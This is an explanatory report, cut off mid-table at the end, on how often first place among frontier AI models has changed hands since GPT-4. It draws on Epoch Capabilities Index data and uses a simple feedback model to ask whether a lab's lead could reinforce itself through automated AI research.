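# Turnover in frontier AI leadership since GPT-4 and what it shows about self-reinforcing leads

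## What would it mean for a lead in AI to reinforce itself?

Large language models are AI programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write computer code and, increasingly, carry out long pieces of work on their own. Since March 2023, when the American company OpenAI released a model called GPT-4, a small group of companies has competed to build the best one, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each held first place. When *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) first described the market in a September 2023 draft, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By the November 2024 revision, sixteen labs had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard.

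If leads in this field tend to grow, one company or country could end up far ahead of everyone else. If they tend to fade, the competition of recent years may continue.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date, and a *frontier lab* is a company that trains frontier models. A *lead* is the gap between first place and the next competitor, measured in months or in capability. A *lag* is the number of months a follower needs to match a capability that the leader has already shown. For example, Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI.

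The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, is the most convenient measure of capability. It combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. On the version in use in September 2026, the original GPT-4 scores 126, OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 of June 2026 scores just over 162.

### Months and points

A lead can stay the same length in months while growing in capability. Epoch AI found that the top ECI score rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024 and by 14 points a year afterward. Reasoning models are language models trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. A follower six months behind was therefore about 3 points short on the older trend and is about 7 points short on the newer one. It still takes six months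 to reach the leader's current score, but a customer who compares the two models on the same day sees more than twice the difference.

A lead measured in points does not convert neatly into months, even when the same organization measures both. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or by 8 points, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, 8 points should equal nearly seven months. At least part of the mismatch comes from the method. For each day, Epoch AI finds the most recent date on which the top model was not *significantly* better than the open one, and this allowance for measurement error shortens the lag.

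The gap grows more on other scales. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates the length of software task that agents can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. In METR data charted by Globaia, this length has doubled every 129 days since 2023. At that rate, a follower that stays 129 days behind the leader can always handle tasks half as long. As the leader goes from two-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks, the follower goes from one hour to 16, so the gap grows from one hour to 16 even though the lag and the ratio stay the same.

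### The factor k

A *self-reinforcing lead* is a lead that itself causes the leader's advantage to grow. A simple rule makes the idea exact:

gap next period = *k* × gap this period + chance

Let a period be six months and the gap be in ECI points. The chance term covers luck on either side, such as a failed training run or an unexpected discovery by a rival. The factor *k* covers everything systematic. With chance left out, a lead of 10 points develops like this:

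| | Start | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5, shrinking | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| *k* = 1, persistent | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| *k* = 1.3, self-reinforcing | 10 | 13 | 16.9 | 22.0 | 28.6 |

After two years, the lead has almost disappeared at 0.5, is unchanged at 1, and has nearly tripled at 1.3.

Economists call this last kind of growth "increasing dominance". In *Investment and market dominance*, Athey and Schmutzler (2001) distinguish a weak form, in which leading firms invest more in improving than their rivals do, from a strong form, in which the leaders' market share also grows. They add that lagging firms sometimes invest heavily and take the lead, even in industries prone to increasing dominance.

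The factor *k* is the net effect of the leader's feedback loop and the followers' catching up. Suppose that being ahead adds 30% to the gap each period, while followers close 50% of it by copying and hiring. Then *k* is 1 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, and the lead shrinks despite the feedback loop. The factor would rise to 1.3 if the loop strengthened from 30% to 80%, or if the followers stopped catching up.

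Chance matters most when leads are small. At *k* = 1.3, a one-point lead grows by 0.3 points in a period. The 90% confidence interval around Claude Fable 5's score runs from 159 to 166, so growth that small would be undetectable. A large enough stroke of luck can also reverse the order. If the leader starts 10 points ahead with *k* at 1.3, and the follower has a breakthrough worth 15 points in the first period, the gap becomes 13 − 15 = −2. The new leader's 2-point advantage then grows to 2.6, 3.4 and 4.4 points over the next three periods. First place can therefore change at any value of *k*, and counting the changes does not measure *k*.

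A widening gap also doesn't prove that the lead caused the widening. If a government cuts off a follower's supply of chips, the gap grows for a reason unrelated to the lead. The choice of scale can also make a constant lag look like a growing one. METR measures the length of tasks, in hours, that models can complete. If that length doubles every 129 days, the gap in hours between a leader and a follower that stays 129 days behind also doubles every 129 days, even if the lead doesn't reinforce itself.

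Measuring a lead in months can mislead in the other direction. Suppose two labs use their own models to help build the next ones, so that each lab gains 6 points in its first half-year, then 8, then 10, then 12. If one starts half a year late, the gap between them grows from 6 points to 8, 10 and then 12, while the lag stays at six months. The leader moves faster because it is ahead, which meets the definition of a self-reinforcing lead, but someone who counted only months would see no change.

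### Four proposed loops

The lab with the best model earns more from it and can spend the money on chips to train the next one. Its users supply data that rivals never see, in the form of questions, corrections and choices. It also attracts researchers, who like to work where the strongest models and the most chips already are. And because AI speeds up AI research, the lab with the best model also has the best tool for building the next one.

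The evidence is mixed on how much effect the loops through money, data and staff have had so far. Korinek and Vipra accept that a data loop exists but say user data is not the main source of improvement in these models. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that the market tends towards monopoly only once the data loop is strong enough relative to the rate at which data loses its value, much as a lead starts to grow only once *k* passes 1. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reports that top firms are taking a rising share of AI hires.

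The research loop is different in kind because it depends on the leader's better internal model, which is harder for a rival to get than money, data or people. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had a model in third place on a leading leaderboard within 17 months, and Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign of how open the market was to anyone willing to spend enough. They call the research loop an "intelligence feedback loop" and say the leader pulls further and further ahead as long as progress does not become harder too fast. In the extreme case, called *automated AI research*, AI systems do most of the work of designing, running and interpreting the experiments that improve AI.

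### The dispute over durable leads

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model similar in performance to OpenAI's o1. Later that month, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the US should enforce its limits on chip sales to China more firmly. If China could not get millions of chips, he wrote, only the US and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a while. He added that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones.

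Amodei offered this only as a possibility and said it was unclear whether such a one-sided world would last. The lead he described would belong to a group of countries and would begin with a shortage of chips on the other side. He also expected several American companies to have all the chips they needed, so he was not predicting here that one of them would outrun the others.

Amodei made a separate prediction about companies that is much easier to check. Labs were still spending so little on the reinforcement learning stage of training that any company with a strong base model could afford to produce a reasoning model. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly as spending on that stage rose to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. His argument rests on cost, so the prediction could come true even if AI does no research.

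By August 2025 others were drawing the opposite lesson from the same competition. David Sacks, then a White House special adviser for AI and crypto, argued in a post on X, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), that believers in a rapid take-off had predicted the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead the top models clustered around similar scores and companies kept leapfrogging each other, which he thought should be impossible in a take-off. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) concluded from the post that the fear of one model dominating the rest now looked far-fetched. Sacks allowed that things could change. That caveat is needed because leapfrogging in 2025 is good evidence that no take-off had happened by then, but weaker evidence about later years.

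The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gave a fuller version that December, though not in reply to Amodei. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) asked whether the first lab to achieve continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as human workers do, would pull far ahead of the rest. He thought it would not. He expected the ability to arrive in stages, with human-level performance perhaps 5 to 10 years off, and he expected rivals to work out how each stage functioned by using the product. He also guessed that returns would diminish, with the first thousand copies of an AI consultant learning a great deal from their work and the next thousand learning less.

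Patel's remaining reason was that earlier supposed flywheels, including user engagement and synthetic data (training material that models generate), had "done very little to diminish the greater and greater competition" between the companies. The big three changed places every month or less. Something had so far neutralised any runaway advantage, and he suggested talent poaching, rumour mills and reverse engineering as possible causes.

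With the unstated steps filled in, the inference runs as follows:

1. First place keeps passing among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and other labs are not far behind.
2. When one lab makes an advance, its rivals soon reproduce it.
3. Feedback loops such as user engagement and synthetic data were already running, and they did not make anyone's lead grow.
4. Some force that carries knowledge between labs therefore cancels whatever a leader gains from being ahead.
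5. The same force will be strong enough to cancel the next loop too.
6. So no lab will run away with the next advance.

Patel presented this as a starting expectation and applied it to continual learning. Anyone who uses turnover as evidence about automated AI research is putting a different feedback loop into premise 5, and the argument then depends much more on that premise.

Patel's conclusion depends on the earlier flywheels having been strong but outweighed by catching up, and the value of *k* alone can't establish that. Suppose the record showed that *k* has been 0.8. A strong loop and stronger catching up would produce that value (1 + 0.3 − 0.5), but so would a weak loop and modest catching up (1 + 0.05 − 0.25). If a new loop that adds 0.4 replaced the old one, *k* would rise to 0.9 in the first case, and leads would still shrink. In the second case it would rise to 1.15, and leads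 would grow. If the earlier flywheels were weak, we learn little from their failure about how strong catching up is.

A commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argued that continual learning, which might otherwise take another 5 to 15 years, could take only 1 to 3 if models come to do nearly all the coding and can also interpret experiments and suggest new ones. If this fivefold acceleration began inside one lab, a rival six months behind would trail by as much progress as used to take two and a half years.

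## Who has held the lead since GPT-4, and for how long?

Patel wrote that the big three changed places every month or less, but the lead on the ECI has changed more slowly. In a 2026 study, Epoch AI counted 17 models that took first place after GPT-4, up to June 2026, and the median one kept it for about seven weeks. Several of them replaced an older model from the same company, so the lead has passed between labs even less often. GPT-4 kept first place for 352 days.

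These figures need some care, because many of the gaps between one leader and the next are smaller than the error in measuring them.

### How 50 benchmarks become one score

According to Epoch AI, the best models get nearly everything on a benchmark right within one to three years, and its scores no longer distinguish them. So no single benchmark can usefully compare GPT-4 with a model from late 2026.

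The ECI gets around this by joining many tests together. It treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as an S-shaped (logistic) function of the distance between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope *s* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 should score 12%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 88%. Expected scores then level off, reaching 98% at 160 and 99.8% at 170. The benchmark therefore separates models well between about 125 and 155, but hardly at all above that.

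Epoch AI estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, since neither is known in advance, by finding the values that best fit all the recorded results. If models that do well elsewhere do badly on a test, that test must be hard. Overlapping results also allow comparisons between models that have no useful test in common. For example, Epoch AI can compare GPT-4 with Claude Fable 5 if GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet share one set of benchmarks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 share a harder set, and GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 share an even harder one.

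The resulting scores have no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. Only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the task length that METR measures when the index launched.

The results come from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' announcements. Developers may publish only flattering results, but the other two sources reduce that bias because they report good and bad results alike. They don't help when a lab tunes its model to popular benchmarks, which can make the model look more capable than it is. A model needs at least four results to get a score, and a highly specialized model can score low despite being excellent in its own field.

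A score can be wrong because the tests behind it were few or badly matched to the model. Epoch AI's data from September 2026 give GPT-4's score a 90% interval of 121 to 130, which is wider than the gain in the top score between March 2023 and June 2024. Epoch AI also fits all models and benchmarks jointly, so adding a benchmark or model can shift the scores of old models that nobody has retested.

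In November 2026 Epoch AI also changed its statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a method that gives better-justified uncertainty ranges and allows direct comparisons, such as the probability that one model is more capable than another. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the change moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. But in four of the 17 changes of leader in the September data, the new leader was ahead by less than one point.

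Perfect scores make high capabilities hard to estimate. In the formula above, no finite capability produces exactly 100%, so anyone fitting the curve has to treat a perfect score as slightly lower. On the invented benchmark, treating 100% as 99% implies a capability of about 163, while treating it as 99.9% implies nearly 175. Including other benchmarks reduces the effect, but leading models now reach such scores regularly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 100% on one benchmark and 99.9% on another. Tim H (2026) raised the problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, a few days after the new method appeared.

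### The longest leads

For its study of lead lengths, Epoch AI took every model that beat all earlier ones on release and counted the days until the next such model came out. The count starts on 14 March 2023, GPT-4's release date, because results for earlier models are too sparse. These are the six longest leads:

| Model | Company | Reached first place | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
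| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

GPT-4's lead was 3.6 times as long as the next one. It was also wide, with GPT-4 scoring 126 on the September data and no other company's model released in 2023 scoring above about 121. Even OpenAI struggled to improve on GPT-4 at first. The version of GPT-4 Turbo that Epoch AI dates to January 2024 scores a fraction of a point lower.

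The exact lengths depend on which day counts as a release. The 98-day figure for o1 counts to 25 March 2025, but Epoch AI's September data list 31 March as the release date of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took the lead from o1. Using that date would make o1's lead 104 days.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5

The next table lists every model that set a new high when it was released, using Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their scores define the scale.

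| First place from | Model | Company | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 | 121–130 |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 | 122–129 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | OpenAI | 127.6 | 123–129 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 | 124–131 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 | fixed |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 | 133–138 |
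| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 | 141–144 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.6 | 143–147 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 145–149 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 | 146–151 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | fixed |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 | 149–152 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.1 | 151–155 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 153–157 |
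| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 | 154–160 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 | 156–161 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 159–165 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 159–166 |

This list and the study's both have 17 models after GPT-4. This one includes Claude Fable 5, which the study left out because it ranked just below GPT-5.5 Pro, so the study's list must include at least one model that is missing here.

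Claude 3 Opus took first place from GPT-4 by 0.3 points. Three more models took first place over the next four months, but the top score rose by less than 4 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's first reasoning models then raised it by more than 12 points in six months. Google led twice, with Gemini 2.5 Pro for two or three weeks in the spring of 2025, depending on the release date used, and with Gemini 3 Pro for 23 days that autumn.

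Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs never led. xAI came closest in July 2025, when it released Grok 4 with a score of 146.9 while o3-pro led with 147.5.

Epoch AI counts any increase in the central estimate as a change of leader. It expects that several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. A cruder and stricter test is to use the intervals in the table and count a new leader only when its whole interval lies above the old leader's. GPT-4 then leads for 18 months, until o1-mini, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes within a tenth of a point of displacing it earlier. The leaders after GPT-4 are o1-mini, o1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, which makes six changes compared with Epoch AI's 17.

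On this stricter count, each of the five leads between GPT-4's and GPT-5.4 Pro's lasted 96 to 120 days. No model had clearly displaced GPT-5.4 Pro by 1 September 2026, almost six months after its release. Imprecise measurement may explain this more than weak competition does, since the uncertainty intervals for 2026 models are about twice as wide as o1's.

Another model usually edged ahead of the leader on the central estimate after seven weeks, but three to four months is a better guide to how long a leader went without a clearly better rival. Apart from GPT-4, every model that led before 2026 lost its place within a few months by either measure.

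### The second half of 2026

Claude Fable 5 is the least certain entry in the sequence of leaders. It scores 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro in the September data, but 0.3 points below it in the slightly older data used in the study of lead lengths. The order changed because Epoch AI refitted the index.

The record depends heavily on whether Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro on 9 June. If it did, GPT-5.5 Pro led for 47 days and Fable 5 for at least 84. If it didn't, GPT-5.5 Pro led for 131 days, from 23 April until at least 1 September, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 both fell just short of it in July. That would be the longest lead since GPT-4's.

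OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 3 September. The first comparison after the launch, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra a score of 166, 2 points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and 4 more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1 was also available by 3 September, so it may have briefly held first place before Astra's launch.

Seven weeks later, the top scores were closer together. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, as of 23 October, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place at 169. GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, so five models from three companies were within 3 points of each other. Astra's score had risen by 3 points since its launch and Fable 5.1's by 2, another sign that early scores are provisional.

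This was the closest Google had come to the top since February. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash had scored only 157 in early September. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. That 13-day gap is more than a quarter of the median lead. OpenAI also released Astra to a limited set of organizations before opening it to paying customers.

Astra and Opus 5.5 were tied, but under the new Bayesian method, Bogaart and colleagues gave Astra a 72% probability of being the more capable model. They gave it a 99% probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1, which was only 3 points behind in October. A gap of a few points can therefore be reliable when both models have enough good test results.

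Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored 174, 5 points above Astra and also above the trend for reasoning models. No new leader had raised the top score by so much since o1 in December 2024. When Fable 5.2 was released, Astra had led or shared the lead for at least 67 days, a little longer than GPT-5 did in 2025.

OpenAI responded within about a week with GPT-6.2 Astra. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it second to Fable 5.2 on that index, a rival to the ECI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes the same two models as the top two on the ECI. Fable 5.2 therefore probably leads as of early December 2026, with GPT-6.2 Astra second.

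### Other measures, other leaders

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, also combines many tests into one index, which sometimes ranks models differently. In September, when Astra led the ECI by 2 points, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 and level with OpenAI's previous model. Gemini 3.1 Pro never led the ECI, but it went straight to the top of Artificial Analysis' index in February, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Gemini Takes the Lead*.

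Both indexes depend on how someone chooses and weights the tests, and Artificial Analysis also revises which tests it uses. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on its index in September, but by November a score of 57 put a model on par with it.

Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by visitors' votes instead. A visitor to the site types in a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the wins and losses into chess-style ratings. Its text ranking of 18 November 2026 drew on 9.2 million votes for 422 models. Arena (2026) describes the ranking as a test of which model is best at everyday chat.

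Google ranked much higher here than on the ECI. Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,526 points, and two other Gemini 4 models, Argon and Neon, were second and third. Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth and Claude Opus 5.5 fifth. No OpenAI model made the top ten. Neither did Claude Fable 5.2, although it was only nine days old and may not have collected enough votes.

Arena and the ECI had already put different models in first place twice that year. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from January ranks Gemini 3 Pro first and xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking second. Claude Opus 4.6 led in April, according to MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026).

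| Date | First on the ECI | First on another measure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), Arena |
| Late February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google), Artificial Analysis |
| 8 April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), Arena |
| Early September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic), Artificial Analysis |
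| Mid-November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), Arena |

The gaps on Arena are small. On the usual scale for such ratings, the 5 points between first and second place mean voters would prefer Gemini 4 Carbon to Gemini 4 Argon about 51 times in 100. They would prefer it to Claude Fable 5.1, which was 24 points behind in eighth place, about 53 times in 100.

A model's age also matters surprisingly little on Arena. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored one point above Fable 5.1 there, although it scored about 11 points lower on the ECI. This is probably because most everyday requests are no longer hard for either model, so votes depend on tone, length and layout. A large lead in difficult work might therefore add little to a lab's Arena score, and the top lab on Arena may not be the one ahead in difficult work.

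The two kinds of measure are therefore relevant to different feedback loops. Arena is more relevant to the loops through users and money, since it records what ordinary people like when they don't know whose product they are using. Skill at long technical tasks matters more for the research loop, and even the overall ECI can rank the wrong lab first for that purpose. Astra took first place in September, helped greatly by a record score of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks. But on software engineering, which is closer to the daily work of AI research, Lee found Fable 5.1 still ahead, by 167 to 164.

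## Did the lead pass between companies or between one company's models?

The lead did both, in almost equal measure. Of the 17 changes of leader in Epoch AI's September data, nine moved first place from one company to another and eight replaced an OpenAI model with a newer OpenAI model. Neither Google nor Anthropic replaced a leading model of its own. Grouping the models by company gives nine stretches between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5:

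| Company | From | Until | Days | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
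| Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |

OpenAI held first place for 1,014 of these 1,183 days, or 86%. Anthropic held it for 124 days and Google for 45. If Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 31 March 2025 rather than 25 March, six days move from Google to OpenAI.

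The imbalance grew after reasoning models arrived. Between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026, OpenAI lost first place only twice, each time to Google for about three weeks. It led on 590 of the 635 days, or 93%, and Anthropic never led in that period.

### From June to December 2026

The count after 9 June depends on whether Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro, and the study of lead lengths and the September data differ on that. In mid-June the news site ProPakistani reported an even earlier reading of the index, which had Fable 5 ahead by 161 to 160.

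If GPT-6 Astra's lead began on 3 September and Fable 5.2 has led since 9 November, and if OpenAI gets the days on which Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5, the totals from 14 March 2023 to 5 December 2026 are:

| Company | If Fable 5 took the lead in June | If GPT-5.5 Pro kept it until Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,081 days (79%) | 1,167 days (86%) |
| Anthropic | 236 days (17%) | 150 days (11%) |
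| Google | 45 days (3%) | 45 days (3%) |

In the first case, OpenAI lost the lead for only a few weeks at a time until June 2026, when Anthropic took it for 86 days. In the second, this pattern continued until November, apart from any days that Fable 5.1 led before Astra came out. Which company led for those 86 days depends on a difference of less than one point.

### How much the rankings mean

In the study, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29, with an Epoch AI interval of 158 to 170, and Fable 5 scored 161.00, with an interval of 158 to 169. Most other changes of leader are also uncertain. In the September data, the 90% intervals of the old and new leaders overlap in 15 of 17 changes. The exceptions are the arrivals of o1-mini and o1, and only o1-mini's arrival moved the lead to a different company.

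Two models can differ in ability even when the intervals around their scores overlap. The scores can share some of the same error, in which case their difference is more certain than either score alone.

The stricter count in the previous section, which ignored changes of leader where the intervals overlapped, gives a very different history by company. OpenAI leads from March 2023 to November 2025, Google leads for 107 days with Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI then leads until at least 1 September 2026. Anthropic never leads. A challenger has to win by several points to take the lead under this count, so actual turnover was probably higher than it shows, though lower than the ordinary count shows.

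*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimates the uncertainty that near-perfect scores cause. In its deliberately simple model of one very hard mathematics benchmark, a score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The gap between the two best models, often the one people most want to know, is among the hardest to measure.

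Some of the uncertainty comes from choices about how to test a model. Anthropic's safeguards stopped Fable 5 from answering certain prompts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators could count each refusal as a failure or pass the question to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Artificial Analysis, which tested Fable 5 before its launch, found that about 8% of tasks went to Opus 4.8. The choice of how to score that many tasks could easily reverse a ranking decided by a fraction of a point.

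### Paying for more computation

A company can also take first place by using more computation for each answer. Epoch AI uses each model's best result on each benchmark across all settings, including reasoning effort. OpenAI also sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more computation per answer, which count as separate models. Five of OpenAI's 13 leading models were Pro versions.

The gain from the extra computation has grown over time. In the September data, o3-pro beat o3 by 0.5 points and GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3. GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro beat their standard versions by 1.8, 2.1 and 3.0 points.

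Leaving out the Pro models reduces the number of lead changes from 17 to 15, but each company spends the same number of days in first place because OpenAI's standard models took the lead on the same dates. Some gaps change size without the Pro models. Fable 5's lead over OpenAI's best model grows from 0.8 points to 3.8, and Fable 5 also comes out ahead in the study's data. Whether Anthropic took the lead in June therefore depends partly on whether the comparison should include OpenAI's most expensive setting. Fable 5's score also came from high-effort settings, so leaving out only the Pro models is not obviously fairer.

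Two models with the same score can also cost very different amounts to run. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1 on one index of coding work at about 40% lower cost per task. The ECI does not measure this difference, which would matter to a lab that wants to run thousands of AI researchers at once.

### Releases that take turns

Even with perfect measurement, first place among released models can keep passing between labs while one lab stays ahead throughout, because labs improve continuously but release models only every few months.

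Suppose labs A and B both improve by 1.25 ECI points a month, close to the recent pace. A is always exactly one month ahead. Each lab releases its best model every four months, and B's releases fall halfway between A's. If B's capability starts at 150, the public sees the following:

| Month | Who releases | Score if A is 1 month ahead | First place | Score if A is 3 months ahead | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
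| 0 | A | 151.25 | A | 153.75 | A |
| 2 | B | 152.50 | B | 152.50 | A |
| 4 | A | 156.25 | A | 158.75 | A |
| 6 | B | 157.50 | B | 157.50 | A |
| 8 | A | 161.25 | A | 163.75 | A |
| 10 | B | 162.50 | B | 162.50 | A |

With a one-month lead, first place alternates between A and B forever, because each time B releases a model, A's newest public model is two months old and B is only one month behind. With a three-month lead, B always falls 1.25 points short, so A always stays first. In both cases the lead is constant, so *k* is exactly 1.

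If A's lead is shorter than two months, the time between A's release and B's, each lab is in first place half the time, even though A is always better; if it is longer, A is in first place all the time. The share of days in first place is therefore a poor guide to the size of a lead. OpenAI's 93% could come from an advantage of only a couple of months.

A growing lead can produce the same pattern. Suppose A starts half a month ahead and its lead grows by 30% every six months, so that *k* is 1.3. The lead takes more than two and a half years to reach two months, and until then A and B keep trading first place. An observer who took the turnover as proof that leads fade would be wrong, and wouldn't find out until the turnover stopped.

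Real release dates have had similar effects. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. In the study's data, Opus 4.6 scored 155.6, enough to beat the previous leader, GPT-5.2 Pro, but GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9. If OpenAI had released nothing until its next model on 5 March, Anthropic would have led for four weeks.

Google's first lead was partly due to the timing of releases. According to Epoch AI's table, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place from o1 between those dates. Google may still have had the better model for a while, since OpenAI may have improved o3 between December and April, but we can't tell from the release dates alone.

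### What a change of leader proves

When a new company takes first place, it must have trailed the old leader's public models by less time than the beaten model had been out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed GPT-4o 38 days after GPT-4o's release, Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5 Pro after 42 days, and Fable 5, if it did take the lead, passed GPT-5.5 Pro after 47. OpenAI's public lead over the new leader was therefore less than seven weeks each time. This assumes the scores are right, and it applies only to released models, because a lab may have a better one that it has not yet released.

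The turnover rules out a large lead that kept growing. OpenAI was 5.1 points ahead of every other company in January 2024. With *k* at 1.3 and no bad luck, the gap would have been about 19 points by July 2026, and no rival could have come near first place. Turnover is much weaker evidence about small leads, because the list of leaders would look much the same whether a lead of a few weeks was shrinking, steady or growing.

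Patel's first premise is that first place keeps passing among three companies and that other labs are not far behind. The second part matters more to his argument, and the record supports it well. The first part is true only in a weak sense on the ECI, but his conclusion does not depend on it. A rival that was always six weeks behind and never led would be equally good evidence that knowledge spreads quickly.

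### Measuring the gap itself

A better statistic is the size of the gap between companies on the same date, which is how Epoch AI measures the gap between open and closed models. The next table uses the September scores to compare OpenAI's best released model with the best from any other company. The average counts every day in the half-year.

| Half-year | OpenAI's margin on the first day | Average margin |
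|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 11.5 | 5.7 |
| January–June 2024 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| July–December 2024 | −1.2 | 1.9 |
| January–June 2025 | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| January–June 2026 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

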